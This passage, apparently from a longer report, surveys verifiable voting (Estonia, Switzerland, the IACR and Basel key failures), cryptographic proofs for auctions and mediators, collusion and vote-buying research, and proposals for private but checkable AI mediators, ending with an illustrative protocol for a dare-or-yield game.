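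As far as anyone knows, nobody tried to cheat in either election, so neither election showed whether voters would recognise a wrong code or whether officials would believe voters who reported one. Testing this in a real election would mean altering real votes, which no election authority could permit. Researchers have to use mock elections, where nothing is at stake. A mediator has more freedom, because it could insert errors into practice rounds and count how many its clients catch.

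### Estonia and Switzerland

Estonia has used binding internet voting since 2005. A voter who casts a ballot on a computer can check it by scanning a code on the screen with her phone. The code contains the random number used to encrypt her ballot. The phone fetches the encrypted ballot from the election server and uses the number to identify the candidate it contains.

Estonian voters can use a phone to check the ballot they cast, whereas the Benaloh challenge uses up the ballot it tests. However, a voter could show the phone to a vote buyer. Estonia reduces this danger by letting people vote again online, with only the last ballot counting, or on paper, which cancels the electronic ballot. The buyer therefore cannot be sure that the vote he saw will count. Re-voting also creates a risk, because malware could wait until the voter has checked her ballot and then cast a different one. The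 system has to warn her if a later ballot replaces the one she checked.

Only a few percent of Estonian internet voters have used the phone check, according to official counts. Estonia has decided to allow voting by smartphone in March 2027. The check protects against an infected device only if it runs on a different one, so someone who votes on her only phone would have to borrow another to get that protection.

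Swiss voters can compare the codes on their screens with those on a card sent by post. An infected computer that changed a vote would not have the code the voter expected to see. In Basel-Stadt, a computer without an internet connection generates the codes for these cards, according to the Staatskanzlei's *E-Voting Basel-Stadt*. Voters compare the codes by eye, so nobody can tell from server logs how many do so.

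Kiniry and Zimmerman count more than 300 federal trials of electronic voting in Switzerland, but the country still limits who may take part. In March 2026, four cantons offered electronic voting: Basel-Stadt, St. Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau. Basel-Stadt opened it to just over 10,000 citizens living abroad and 30 voters with disabilities, according to Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt*.

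### The cryptographers who lost a key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main society of academic cryptographers, uses Helios to elect its officers. In autumn 2025, its members voted for a month to fill seven positions. Three trustees each held one part of the decryption key. Helios needed all three parts to decrypt the result, but one trustee, Moti Yung, had lost his.

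The ballots were intact and anyone could still check their proofs, but nobody could compute the result. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a notice that Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. It said the election needed all three keys so that no two trustees could conspire to read individual votes or find out the result on their own.

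The association announced the failure on 21 November and started a new election the same day. According to heise online's *WTF*, it decided that future elections would need only two of the three keys and that trustees would have to follow a written procedure for looking after them. Yung resigned as a trustee. He is an accomplished cryptographer who co-wrote the *Mirrored Commitment* paper on mix-nets, so a lack of expertise does not explain the loss.

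Moving from three of three to two of three lowers the risk that lost keys destroy the result but raises the risk of collusion. Suppose each trustee independently loses a key with probability *p*. With three of three, a single loss destroys the result, so the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>. With two of three, at least two trustees must lose their keys, so the probability is 3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup>. Suppose also that each trustee is willing to conspire with probability *q*. The probability that enough trustees are willing is *q*<sup>3</sup> when all three are needed and 3*q*<sup>2</sup> − 2*q*<sup>3</sup> when any two are enough. The table uses 2% for both *p* and *q* and adds Takoma Park's arrangement, in which any two of four trustees could open the data.

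| Keys needed | Chance of losing the result | Chance that trustees can read the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 1 in 17 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Two of three | 1 in 845 | 1 in 845 |
| Two of four | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 430 |

With these numbers, the IACR's old rule guarded very heavily against the less likely failure, but that failure is also the worse one. A society knows when a key is lost and can repeat the election, whereas nobody may ever find out that two trustees secretly read the votes, and a new election won't make them forget. Two of three is clearly better for an organisation with forgetful but honest trustees. Three of three may still be worth the occasional lost round if the trustees have strong reasons to pry, as competing firms would if they held the keys to a mediator.

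Another option is to back up the keys. Louvain also needed every trustee's key, and it left copies with a notary. Backups guard against a lost USB stick without reducing the number of trustees who must cooperate. But a notary able to use all the copies could read every vote alone, so the trustees would have to seal or encrypt the copies.

Takoma Park had a better safeguard than any of these, paper ballots that officials knew they could still count if too many trustees forgot their passwords. The officials also chose a low threshold because they were unsure who would be available.

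### The locked ballot box in Basel

In Basel-Stadt, the canton's own electoral board decrypts the electronic votes on a computer that is never online. To do this, the board needs a code stored on PIN-protected USB sticks, which stopped working before the national vote of 8 March 2026.

Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), by the top-ranked security researcher in Swiss Post's bug bounty programme, reports that the canton warned the Federal Chancellery on Thursday, 5 March. On Friday, the canton told the public that it would probably be unable to count the electronic votes. By then, about 1,800 had arrived, or 3.4% of all votes received. The number reached 2,048 by the time voting closed at noon on Saturday, so more than 200 people voted electronically after the public warning. Computer specialists made several failed attempts to repair the sticks. PCtipp's *E-Voting-Panne im Kanton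 Basel-Stadt* (2026) carries the canton's announcement that it had no options left.

The IACR's members could vote again, but the people of Basel had taken part in a national vote with a fixed date. The president of the cantonal government told parliament that the canton had violated the political rights of those affected. Swissinfo reports that one of them, Christine D'Souza, a former member of that parliament who lives just across the French border, stood outside the city hall with a sign that read "My vote doesn't count". According to Watson's *Nach Panne* (2026), the results were clear enough that the missing votes made no difference. A closer vote would have forced the authorities to decide whether to repeat it.

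The cause remained unclear in the following days. According to SRF's *E-Voting-Panne*, the code was on several sticks and all of them failed. But a member of Basel-Stadt's parliament, the Grosser Rat, complained of conflicting statements about whether one stick or several had failed, and asked whether a backup existed. One security expert suspected that somebody in the Basel offices had overlooked an expiry date, a common mistake with electronic keys. The canton found no sign of outside manipulation. Prosecutors nevertheless opened a criminal investigation into suspected electoral fraud, and the canton promised an external analysis.

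The Federal Chancellery allowed the other three cantons to use electronic voting on 14 June without waiting for that analysis. PCtipp's *Zulassungen für die Abstimmung vom 14. Juni 2026 erteilt* (2026) reports that the Chancellery attributed the failure to irregularities in how Basel had handled its sticks and judged a repeat very unlikely. The three cantons already strictly required two people to carry out each step together. They also agreed to use additional types of storage device and to revise their checklists so that nobody could skip a step.

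Using different types of storage reduces the risk that all the keys fail together. The formulas for lost keys leave out this risk because they assume that each trustee's loss is independent of the others'. If every key is stored on the same product, or one official prepares them all with the same wrong setting, they can all fail at once, and requiring only two of three keys would not help.

Both the canton and the Chancellery stressed that the incident had nothing to do with the voting system supplied by Swiss Post. This is true of the software and the cryptography, which kept the ballots secret even from the people entitled to count them, but votes still went uncounted. Some of the field's leading experts spent years reviewing the system's proofs, which concern false results and broken secrecy and do not cover how a canton stores its keys.

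Basel-Stadt suspended electronic voting until the end of 2026 and dropped a plan to offer it to 30% of its voters that summer. In November 2026, Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reported that Graubünden, Lucerne, Neuchâtel, St. Gallen and Thurgau wanted to expand electronic voting despite the failure.

### The case against verifiable internet voting

In January 2026, 21 computer scientists published a statement through Princeton CITP arguing that internet voting is too insecure for public elections, even with end-to-end verification. The signatories include Ronald Rivest, who helped design the verifiable voting system Scantegrity II.

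They argue that few people will take the extra steps to check a vote, and that those who do check mainly protect their own votes. If a few percent of voters catch the system changing their votes, it can still change everyone else's. The checking app may also show a false result if it runs on the infected phone, and requiring a second device makes voters even less likely to check. A voter who catches a fraud also cannot prove it. Officials can't cancel an election just because some people say that an app showed them the wrong name, since any group willing to lie could then stop an election it expected to lose.

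All of this might also apply to a small fraud at a polling place. The signatories consider the internet worse because one attacker anywhere in the world could change a very large number of votes at once.

Their conclusion that verification adds no useful security is too strong as a general claim. A single competent auditor can still catch a server that falsifies the count, even if no voter checks anything, and ordinary internet voting offers no such protection. Louvain's 30% also suggests that people will look up their ballots if the organisers set aside a day for it before announcing the result. Their argument is much stronger for fraud on the voter's own device. Signed receipts like Louvain's prove which encrypted ballot the server accepted, but not which name the voter touched on her screen.

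Joseph Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman, who developed the VoteSecure protocol that the statement singles out, compare their work to a car's engine. They accept that the checks are voluntary and protect an election only if voters do them. A second device gives the voter an independent view of the encrypted ballot. If it shows the wrong choices, she doesn't cast that ballot and instead tries again or reports the problem. The company that builds the complete system has to make the checks easy to use and plan for infected devices. The system also needs rules for how officials investigate a failed check and what remedy the voter gets.

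Kiniry and Zimmerman defend building the engine by pointing out that remote electronic voting already exists. Some American military and overseas voters return their ballots by email or fax, and the two would rather have vendors use an open design that outsiders can inspect than invent their own in private. The signatories compare VoteSecure with well-run paper voting, while its developers have in mind people who cannot reach a polling place or rely on the mail. VoteSecure could be worse than well-run paper voting and still be better than an emailed ballot.

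Separating the engine from the car still leaves the problem of proof, and leaving that problem to vendors makes sense only if a vendor can solve it. Bradley Tusk, whose foundation paid for VoteSecure, said in a radio interview that each city, county or state could choose its own way of resolving disputes and have its vendor build it in. Andrew Appel, one of the 21, replied on the Princeton CITP blog that they would have nothing to choose from, because nobody knows a method that works. Neither Tusk nor the developers have named one.

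Tusk also pointed out that ordinary elections go wrong all the time, with crates of ballots lost and volunteers failing to turn up. Appel answered that such problems stay local and that officials can usually measure and repair them, whereas an attacker could change electronic votes invisibly and on a huge scale. The Basel failure had features of both. Everyone could see it and tell how many voters it affected, but a fault in a few small objects kept every electronic vote in the canton from being counted, and nobody could repair it.

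### Which objections reach the polling place

Low checking rates are as much a problem for Scantegrity as for any internet system, and in Takoma Park the rate was 4%. The other objections are much weaker against Scantegrity. The voter marks her choice on paper without a computer, so malware cannot change it before it reaches the ballot. Her home computer could display false codes in place of those on the election website, but to hide a fraud it would need the code she copied onto her card, and she can look the code up again on any other device. The hidden codes also give her evidence that is hard to fabricate, though misreading a single digit can make it useless.

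Paper ballots matter more than any of this, because officials can count them by hand if the keys are lost or there are many complaints. Neither the IACR nor Basel could do that. The benefit is limited to polling places, though. Takoma Park gave its postal voters no way to check their codes, so the system was least useful to the people with the best reason to want remote voting.

Polling-place systems are not yet widespread, even where these objections are weakest. In *U.S. Election Expert Perspectives on End-to-end Verifiable Voting Systems*, Haney, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether the United States has a feasible path to adopting them for in-person elections.

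## Earlier uses of the same methods for auctions and other mediators

An auctioneer is more like a mediator than an election official is. The auctioneer takes private bids, applies an announced rule and can tell each bidder only her own result. Cryptographers have designed auctions that bidders can check, and game theorists have looked for ways to do without a mediator. Most of this work consists of theorems and prototypes, so there is less evidence of how well it works in practice than for voting.

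### An auctioneer who has to prove the price

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to her, because her bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays. This is true only if she trusts the auctioneer. Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali (2010), in *Perfect Implementation*, give the example of a bidder who offers $1,000 and hears that she has won at a price of $999. She can't tell whether anybody bid $999 or the auctioneer, who may earn a percentage, made it up. A bidder who expects made-up bids will bid less than her true value, and the item may go to someone who values it less but trusts the auctioneer more. This can happen even when the auctioneer is honest. Agents who distrust a mediator have the same reason to misreport.

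Parkes, Rabin and colleagues (2006), in *Practical Secrecy-Preserving, Verifiably Correct and Trustworthy Auctions*, designed a sealed-bid auction that removes this doubt, and timed a prototype of its cryptography. It has five steps:

1. The auctioneer posts the rule, a deadline and a public encryption key.
2. Each bidder encrypts her bid but sends only a signed hash of the result, for which the auctioneer signs a receipt. It can't read the bid yet, so it can't pass it on to a favoured bidder.
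3. At the deadline, the auctioneer posts all the hashes. A bidder whose hash is missing can appeal, using her receipt or the testimony of notaries, such as law firms, to whom she sent a copy.
4. The bidders hand over their encrypted bids, and anyone can check them against the hashes.
5. The auctioneer decrypts the bids in private, works out the winner and the price, and posts proofs of both.

A bidder might refuse to hand over her bid in step 4, perhaps because the auctioneer has looked at some of the other bids and advised her to withdraw. To prevent this, Parkes and colleagues would use a service that publishes an encryption key now and the matching decryption key an hour later. Bidders use the first key to add a second layer of encryption to their bids, and post the result in advance. When the service publishes the decryption key, everyone can remove that layer, whether or not the bidder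 cooperates.

The auctioneer has to prove that the winning bid is higher than the second and that the second is at least as high as all the others. The encryption lets anyone subtract one hidden bid from another, much as Helios adds hidden votes, so the auctioneer only has to prove that the difference is not negative. The arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so a negative difference would appear as a very large number (modulo 15, −2 is 13), and the auctioneer can rule this out by proving that the difference is small.

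Suppose the auctioneer wants to show that a hidden 5 is less than 16. It encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 and four zeros, and shuffles them. It then picks out four that add up to 5 (the 4, the 1 and two zeros) and shows that their encrypted sum minus the hidden number is an encrypted zero. Observers see it pick four of eight unreadable numbers, as it would for any number from 0 to 15, so they learn only that the hidden number is in that range. To prove that the eight numbers are the right ones, the auctioneer prepares 40 such sets for each claim. It opens 20 of them, chosen at random, and uses the other 20 for the proof. A false claim would survive only if exactly 20 sets were bad and the random choice missed all of them, which has a chance of about 1 in 138 billion.

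To make the random choice, the bidders, the seller and the auctioneer each commit to a random string before the deadline and combine the strings afterwards. If even one of them chose at random, the combination is random. A mediator could make its draws in a similar way if it kept its own string secret.

The auctioneer can also keep the price private. It publishes a proof that an encrypted price is correct and sends the winner the random number needed to decrypt it. The public then knows that the auctioneer followed the rule, but only the winner learns what she owes. A mediator could use the same method to attach a proof to each private recommendation.

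The auctioneer still sees every bid after the deadline and could sell the information. Parkes and colleagues rely on contracts and the auctioneer's concern for its reputation to prevent this, because they thought methods that hide the bids from everyone were too cumbersome for business. They add that a determined rival could bribe an insider anyway. Rabin, Servedio and Thorpe, in *Highly Efficient Secrecy-Preserving Proofs of Correctness of Computations and Applications*, argue that a leak before the deadline can change the result, while a later leak only helps bidders plan for similar auctions. This defence is reasonable for a single sale but weak for a mediator that advises the same firms every month.

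### Splitting a number in two

Rabin and colleagues found a much faster way to prove results, and it needs no special encryption. The prover splits every number into two random parts that add up to it, and either part alone is just a random number.

Suppose two firms report costs of 30 and 45, and the mediator announces a total of 75. All sums in this example keep only their last two digits.

| | Left half | Right half | Value |
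|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 62 | 68 | 30 |
| Second report | 17 | 28 | 45 |
| Total | 79 | 96 | 75 |

The mediator publishes a commitment to each of the six halves, and a random choice decides whether it opens the left column or the right. Observers can then confirm that 62 + 17 = 79 if it opens the left, or that 68 + 28 = 96 if it opens the right. Neither column alone reveals a cost. If the mediator had claimed a total of 80 and kept 79 on the left, it would have had to put 1 on the right, where the sum would be wrong. A false total always makes at least one column wrong, so each test has at least a 50% chance of detecting it.

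The mediator repeats this with fresh halves until the chance that cheating goes undetected is negligible. It opens both halves of the total only in copies it does not use for this test, because observers could otherwise combine the two.

The method also covers multiplication and comparison. Multiplying two split numbers gives four smaller products, which the prover masks with random numbers and lets observers check separately. For comparisons, Rabin and colleagues use Lagrange's theorem that every whole number from zero up is the sum of four squares (15 is 9 + 4 + 1 + 1). If the prover shows that the difference between two bids is such a sum, and that the squared numbers are small enough not to wrap around, the difference can't be negative. The prover can therefore show that it correctly applied any rule made of additions, multiplications and comparisons, which covers far more recommendation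 rules than the Helios method of adding votes.

Rabin and colleagues compared the two methods for a second-price auction with 100 bids, using the same type of desktop processor as Parkes and colleagues.

| | Encrypted bids | Split values |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the proof | 13.4 hours | 4 minutes |
| Downloading the proof | Under 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Checking the proof | 2.7 hours | Under 1 minute |

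This speed requires a large proof. It contains about 73 million commitments and takes up 1.45 gigabytes, most of which the observer downloads but never needs to open. The download time is an estimate for a connection of 2.5 megabytes per second. These figures date from the mid-2000s, and a mediator with three clients would need a far smaller proof.

As a preliminary idea, Rabin and colleagues also suggest replacing the auctioneer with a sealed processor whose outputs are all public. Bidders would have to trust the processor to keep their bids secret, but they could check its calculations from the proof. The processor chooses millions of random numbers and later reveals some of them, so it could leak a bid of 7 by choosing halves that end in 7, and the proof would still pass. To prevent this, they propose a second device that supplies numbered and signed random values, which the processor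 must use in order. The spacing or fonts of the published proof could also carry a message, a problem they leave to others. A mediator that produces its own proofs could secretly pass information to a favoured client in the same ways.

### From auctions back to voting

In *Practical End-to-End Verifiable Voting via Split-Value Representations and Randomized Partial Checking*, Rivest and Rabin (2014) applied the auction method to elections. In their early designs, a single server had access to every voter's choices. In *Efficient End to End Verifiable Electronic Voting Employing Split Value Representations*, Rabin and Rivest removed this weakness by using nine independently controlled servers, arranged in three rows and three columns.

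The voter's tablet turns her vote into three random numbers that add up to it, splits each number into two parts, and sends one number to each row of servers. Each column of servers in turn replaces the numbers with new ones that have the same sum, and shuffles the votes. The servers do this 24 times, producing 24 shuffled lists. Twelve of the lists are then chosen at random for comparison with the original ballots, and the servers open only one part of each split number for that comparison. They open the other 12 lists completely, and all 12 must contain the same votes.

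Votes stay secret as long as no more than two of the nine servers leak. Protecting against three leaking servers would take 16 servers, and protecting against four would take 25. Because the votes come out readable but without names, officials can use any counting rule, including ranked choices. Rabin and Rivest claim the servers could count a million votes and post the proof within a few minutes. Their work suggests how to fix the main weakness of the checkable auctioneer, if someone can find nine operators who won't conspire.

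### Envelopes and a public shuffle

Izmalkov and colleagues distinguish a trusted mediator, who acts in private, from a verifiable one, who performs only public actions. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, a trusted mediator opens the envelopes alone and announces the result, while a verifiable one opens them in front of everyone. They prove that a mediator with envelopes and a machine that shuffles them, like a bingo drum, can keep the bids secret while acting only in public.

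A simple version shows that this is possible. Two players each report yes or no, and a rule assigns an outcome to each of the four combinations. The mediator publicly seals the four outcomes in envelopes and lays them out in a square, with a row for each report by the first player and a column for each report by the second. The first player secretly rearranges the rows to put the one for his report on top, and the second secretly rearranges the columns to put the one for hers on the left. The mediator then opens the top left envelope, which contains the right outcome, and nobody has seen either report.

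If each report is 150 bits long, the square needs 2<sup>300</sup> envelopes, more than there are elementary particles in the universe. The full construction therefore follows the steps of the calculation instead of listing every outcome. Players encode each bit of their reports in five envelopes, each holding a number from 1 to 5. By shuffling envelopes and opening some of them in public, the mediator can reverse a hidden bit, combine two, copy one or toss a hidden coin. These four operations are enough to build any rule, including one that uses random draws, and the number of envelope operations grows only in proportion to the length of the calculation. The envelopes the mediator opens reveal nothing about the reports.

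Izmalkov and colleagues call the result a perfect implementation because the players are in the same strategic position as they would be with an ideal mediator. Each player has the same choices, with the same consequences, and any group of players learns exactly what it would have learned from the ideal mediator's announcement.

Ordinary secure computation, in which the players calculate the result by exchanging messages, gives a weaker guarantee. It may reproduce the designer's intended equilibrium but also create new ones. It can also help players collude. If the protocol requires a bidder to send random numbers, she could hide her valuation in the last digits of one of them, and an accomplice could then adjust his moves. With the envelopes, all players hand in their reports at once and do nothing afterwards, so they have no later message in which to hide a signal.

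This theorem is about physical envelopes and ballot boxes. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2008) note in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* that no one can reproduce these in software under standard assumptions. The mediator also opens the final envelopes in public at the end. This suits an auction but would not work for the dare-or-yield game, in which each player must see only their own instruction. The mediator could instead hand each player the relevant envelopes unopened, but that change would need its own proof.

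### Computing the recommendation without a mediator

The protocol that Dodis, Halevi and Rabin published in 2000 lets two players draw a pair of instructions themselves. In the dare-or-yield game, with 1 for dare and 0 for yield, it works roughly as follows:

1. The first player encrypts the three permitted pairs with a key that only he can open, shuffles them and sends them to the second player.
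2. The second player picks a line at random. She re-encrypts the first half, so that he can't recognise the line, and adds a secret number, say 6, to the second half. She sends both back.
3. The first player decrypts them. The first half is his own instruction. The second half is a 6 or a 7, which means nothing to him, and he returns it.
4. The second player subtracts 6 and has her instruction.

The first player does not know which line the second player picked, and the second does not know what was on it. Zero-knowledge proofs make both follow the protocol. But the first player learns his instruction before the second learns hers, and he could stop there if he dislikes it. Dodis and colleagues deter this with the threat of a punishing move in the game itself. Hubacek and colleagues showed that this threat is not credible in some games.

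With more players, the honest ones can outvote or expose the cheats. Abraham and colleagues worked out how many players this takes when *k* of them may conspire for their own benefit and another *t*, whose goals are unknown, may do anything. They assume each pair of players has a private channel. Their paper *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* gives the corresponding numbers for when messages may arrive late. In the table, *n* is the number of players, and *k* and *t* are both 1 in the last column.

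| What the players can rely on | Condition | Players needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt messages | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 7 |
| Prompt messages, known payoffs and a way to punish cheats | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 6 |
| Prompt messages and a broadcast channel, with a small error | *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | 5 |
| Prompt messages and cryptography, with a small error | *n* > *k* + 3*t* | 5 |
| Prompt messages, cryptography and certified public keys, with a small error | *n* > *k* + *t* | 3 |
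| Messages that may be late | *n* > 4*k* + 4*t* | 9 |
| Messages that may be late, with a small error | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 7 |

The limits for prompt messages are exact in that below them some games have no working protocol, though others may. Certified public keys make a large difference, but the players must then trust whoever certifies the keys. Abraham and colleagues accept this objection but reply that people who work together on the internet in changing groups may find such a system easier to trust than a mediator, and may have no time to hire one.

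A mediator may also need several rounds of messages, with later questions depending on earlier answers. Geffner and Halpern (2019), in *Security in Asynchronous Interactive Systems*, prove that players can carry out any such exchange without the mediator, even when messages arrive late, if fewer than a quarter of the players are malicious, or fewer than a third if they accept a small chance of error. Even when everyone is honest, the outcome can depend on the order in which messages arrive, as when a mediator passes on the first message it receives. Geffner and Halpern's protocol can produce every outcome that was possible with the mediator, and no others.

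A single mediator with proofs has several practical advantages over these protocols. Its proofs expose a false result no matter how many agents are dishonest, so it works as well for two agents as for twenty. The agents only have to submit their reports and check the answer, whereas in a joint computation they have to stay until the end, and Parkes and colleagues point out that bidders who realise they have lost may disrupt it. A single mediator can also use any fast program to find its answer, because it only has to prove that the answer is right, not how it found it.

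Joint computation keeps secrets better because nobody holds all the reports. Agents who fear a leak more than a breakdown should prefer it if there are enough of them to meet the conditions in the table. But two rival firms would do better to keep the mediator and divide it among several operators, as Rabin and Rivest did with their servers.

### Proving properties of a secret rule

All these methods assume that everyone knows the rule. In 2023, Ran Canetti, Amos Fiat and Yannai Gonczarowski showed in *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* that the rule can sometimes be kept secret. Whoever runs the mechanism can commit to the rule, prove that it has certain properties, and later prove that the outcome followed from it.

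A seller might secretly set a price of 60. She publishes a commitment to the price and proves that her rule is to sell at that price to any buyer who reports a higher value. The buyer can't influence the price, so he has no reason to lie, and he can verify this before he reports anything. If he reports 50, the seller proves that the hidden price is above 50, and there is no sale. The buyer never learns that the price was 60. If he reports 70, he pays 60, and the seller opens the commitment.

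The operator of a mediator could use the same approach to protect a commercially valuable formula while proving to the agents that honesty and obedience are in their interest. The agents would have to choose carefully which properties to demand, because even a fixed price of a million gives the buyer no reason to lie, and a firm may do best to obey a rule that strongly favours the other firm. Each outcome also reveals a little of the rule, so the rule becomes less secret with use. The work is a theoretical framework with proofs, and it does not need a trusted third party to keep the rule secret.

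### Receipts for bids and reports

The random number used to encrypt a bid works as a receipt that can prove what the bid was, as it does for votes in Helios. Parkes and colleagues say they did not address this problem. Suppose five bidders agree to let one of them, Ann, win cheaply, and the other four promise to bid no more than 40. If Ann pays 90 and no outsider took part, she knows that somebody broke the agreement. Receipts would let her find out who, so the ring could enforce the agreement.

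Masayuki Abe and Koutarou Suzuki described a receipt-free auction in 2002. Each bidder knows the exponent connecting the base numbers in her commitment, which lets her open it in more than one way. She can therefore show a bidding ring a convincing opening for a bid she never made. She proves in a private booth that she knows the exponent, then sends the auctioneers the true opening through a channel that nobody can tap. The scheme is a theoretical design, and its physical assumptions are much the same as those of receipt-free voting.

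Receipt-freeness can't protect a bidder who wins against a coercer's orders, because the result exposes her. Agents who use a mediator often have this problem, since their actions are visible. In the dare-or-yield game, a player needs no receipt to learn what the other did, and if players normally obey the mediator, the move reveals its instruction. Receipt-freeness is more useful for agents' reports to the mediator, which may never become public.

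Joint computation can create receipts too. Canetti and Rosario Gennaro pointed out in 1996 that the messages players exchange can commit them to their inputs, so that somebody can later force them to explain what they sent. They proved that players can compute any function and still be able to give a false but believable explanation, as long as fewer than half are corrupt or under coercion. Their protocol needs only public channels and a standard cryptographic assumption, but it deals with coercers who arrive after the computation. In 2015, Joël Alwen and colleagues dealt with coercers who give orders during the computation, and with protocols that run alongside others. Their construction requires every player to have an honestly made, tamper-proof device such as a smart card. Both results are theorems, and their assumptions resemble those behind coercion-resistant voting.

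### Bribery on blockchains

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure) in 2019, and the clr.fund project has used it to let people decide how to divide donations among software projects. Each participant registers a public key on the blockchain and sends encrypted votes to a coordinator. She can also send an encrypted message that replaces her key, after which votes signed with the old one no longer count. She can show a briber the vote she sent, but she can't prove that she hadn't already changed her key. The coordinator counts the valid votes and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the result is correct.

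The coordinator is in almost the same position as the auctioneer in Parkes and colleagues' protocol. It can't falsify the count or ignore a message without the proof failing, but it can read every vote and could tell a briber who has cheated him. MACI also fails if a participant hands over her key as soon as she registers, because the briber can then change the key before she does. This fits Qiao and colleagues' theorem that a voter without an earlier secret has no lasting advantage over her coercer.

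Trusted hardware gives bribers a stronger method. A trusted processor runs a program in a sealed area and signs a statement identifying the program, so outsiders know what it will do. In 2018, Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels described how to use such hardware to buy votes automatically. The voter's key is created inside the hardware, where the program signs only the votes that the buyer has paid for. The voter never sees the key, so she can't secretly replace it, and she can trust the program to pay her. Nobody else needs to know about the arrangement. Juels, James Austgen and colleagues built a prototype in 2023.

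The same year, Mahimna Kelkar and colleagues, including Juels and Buterin, proposed that participants should prove that they know their own keys and that their use of those keys is free of any such restriction. A mediator may need a similar test when participants register. Software agents are easier to bind than people, because the whole agent can run inside the sealed area. A competitor could check that an agent runs a program that always misreports in the competitor's favour before paying for it.

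## Designing a private but checkable AI mediator

The auction proofs cover rules made of additions, multiplications and comparisons, but many questions people might bring to a mediator don't fit such a rule. In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, the security expert Bruce Schneier gives the example of two people who want to know which of their business plans is the riskier investment without showing each other the plans. An AI model could read both plans, answer the question and keep no copy.

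Schneier was commenting on *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), which proposed this use of AI models. In its scheme, the parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on what can go in and come out. For example, two people who want to know which of them is richer each enter a whole number, and the system lets the model answer only "first" or "second".

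### What the privacy of an AI third party rests on

Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must retain nothing between sessions. The system around it must control all information entering or leaving, and users must be able to verify that it does. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. They write that current technology only partly meets each condition. They call the resulting guarantees "heuristic" because these depend on assumptions about the model and its surroundings rather than on a hard mathematical problem.

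An outsider can check some of this if the model runs inside trusted hardware. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), users can verify the model's hash and the hardware's security properties before sharing any data. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) studies a setup where a buyer's and a seller's AI agents examine an invention inside such hardware, which deletes everything if they don't reach a deal.

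This kind of check has gaps. Full verification requires the operator to publish its code and model, which lets attackers practise on the model in private. Shumailov and colleagues add that the secure graphics processors of the time could not guarantee that data in memory stayed confidential or that nothing remained after a session, so careful operators would have to switch the machines off and on again. Timing and power use can also leak secrets. Proof of which model is running does not show that its answers are correct.

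Schneier suggests that the parties take the model into their own laboratory and test it "a gazillion times", though he still considers the idea mostly science fiction. One of his readers asked how anyone would know that the operator had deleted the model. Another pointed out that two people who want to compare incomes could use a trivial program instead of an AI model.

An experiment by Shumailov and colleagues supports the second reader. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, a thousand networks of 5 to 25 points and asked whether a proposed colouring avoided giving linked points the same colour. It answered correctly 35% of the time, but more often wrote a correct program to do the check. Newer models would probably do better at the direct task, but a short program would still be easier to check. A mediator could therefore use an AI model only to turn business plans or other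 free text into a few figures, and use a program to apply the recommendation rule.

### Mediators and checks for AI agents in 2026

Experiments suggest that AI agents benefit from mediators. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 agents traded goods in a simulated market where they could take delivery without paying. Of the eight arrangements tested, mediation held up best when saboteurs joined the market. The strongest attack cut the honest agents' gains by 13.3% but never stopped trade. The agents proposed designs for the mediator and voted on them, much as agents do in the earlier benchmark *CoopEval* (2026). But the mediator was part of the simulation software, so the agents had no reason to ask whether it followed the winning design.

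Other researchers have built checks for AI agents, mostly on what the agents say or do. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) puts a program between two negotiating agents to check the form of their messages and flag odd offers, such as one that is worse for the sender than its previous one. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025) shows how to prove facts about messages without revealing their contents. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe a program that lets an agent act only if the agent supplies a proof that the action respects a contract. Anyone can host the program, because both parties verify it before they sign. When a contract depends on a matter of opinion, such as how good a hotel is, the parties choose a model and a prompt in advance and accept the recorded answer as final.

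No proposal from 2026 seems to adapt verifiable voting to a mediator that gives private recommendations. The design below is therefore only an illustration, and nobody has built or attacked it.

### A design for the dare-or-yield game

In the game introduced at the beginning, the mediator draws one of three pairs of instructions with equal probability: both players yield, only the first dares, or only the second dares. The players report nothing to the mediator, so a check only has to cover how it draws and delivers the instructions.

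1. The mediator publishes the rule and prepares 1,000 draws. For each draw, it lists the three pairs in a secret random order and commits to each player's half of each line separately. It posts the 6,000 commitments on a public log.
2. A public random number picks 500 of the draws. The mediator opens these completely, anyone can check that each contains the three permitted pairs, and the mediator discards them.
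3. For each remaining draw, both players commit to a number from 0 to 2. Once the log holds all these commitments, they reveal the numbers. The sum of the two numbers, divided by 3, leaves a remainder that picks the line.
4. When a round begins, the mediator privately shows each player its own half of the chosen line. The player checks this against the commitment on the log before it moves.

Suppose draw 412 contains the following list.

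| Line | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yield | Dare |
| 1 | Dare | Yield |
| 2 | Yield | Yield |

Both players chose the number 2. The sum is 4, which leaves 1, so the first player learns "dare" and the second learns "yield". Both know that the mediator used line 1, but neither can see the rest of the list.

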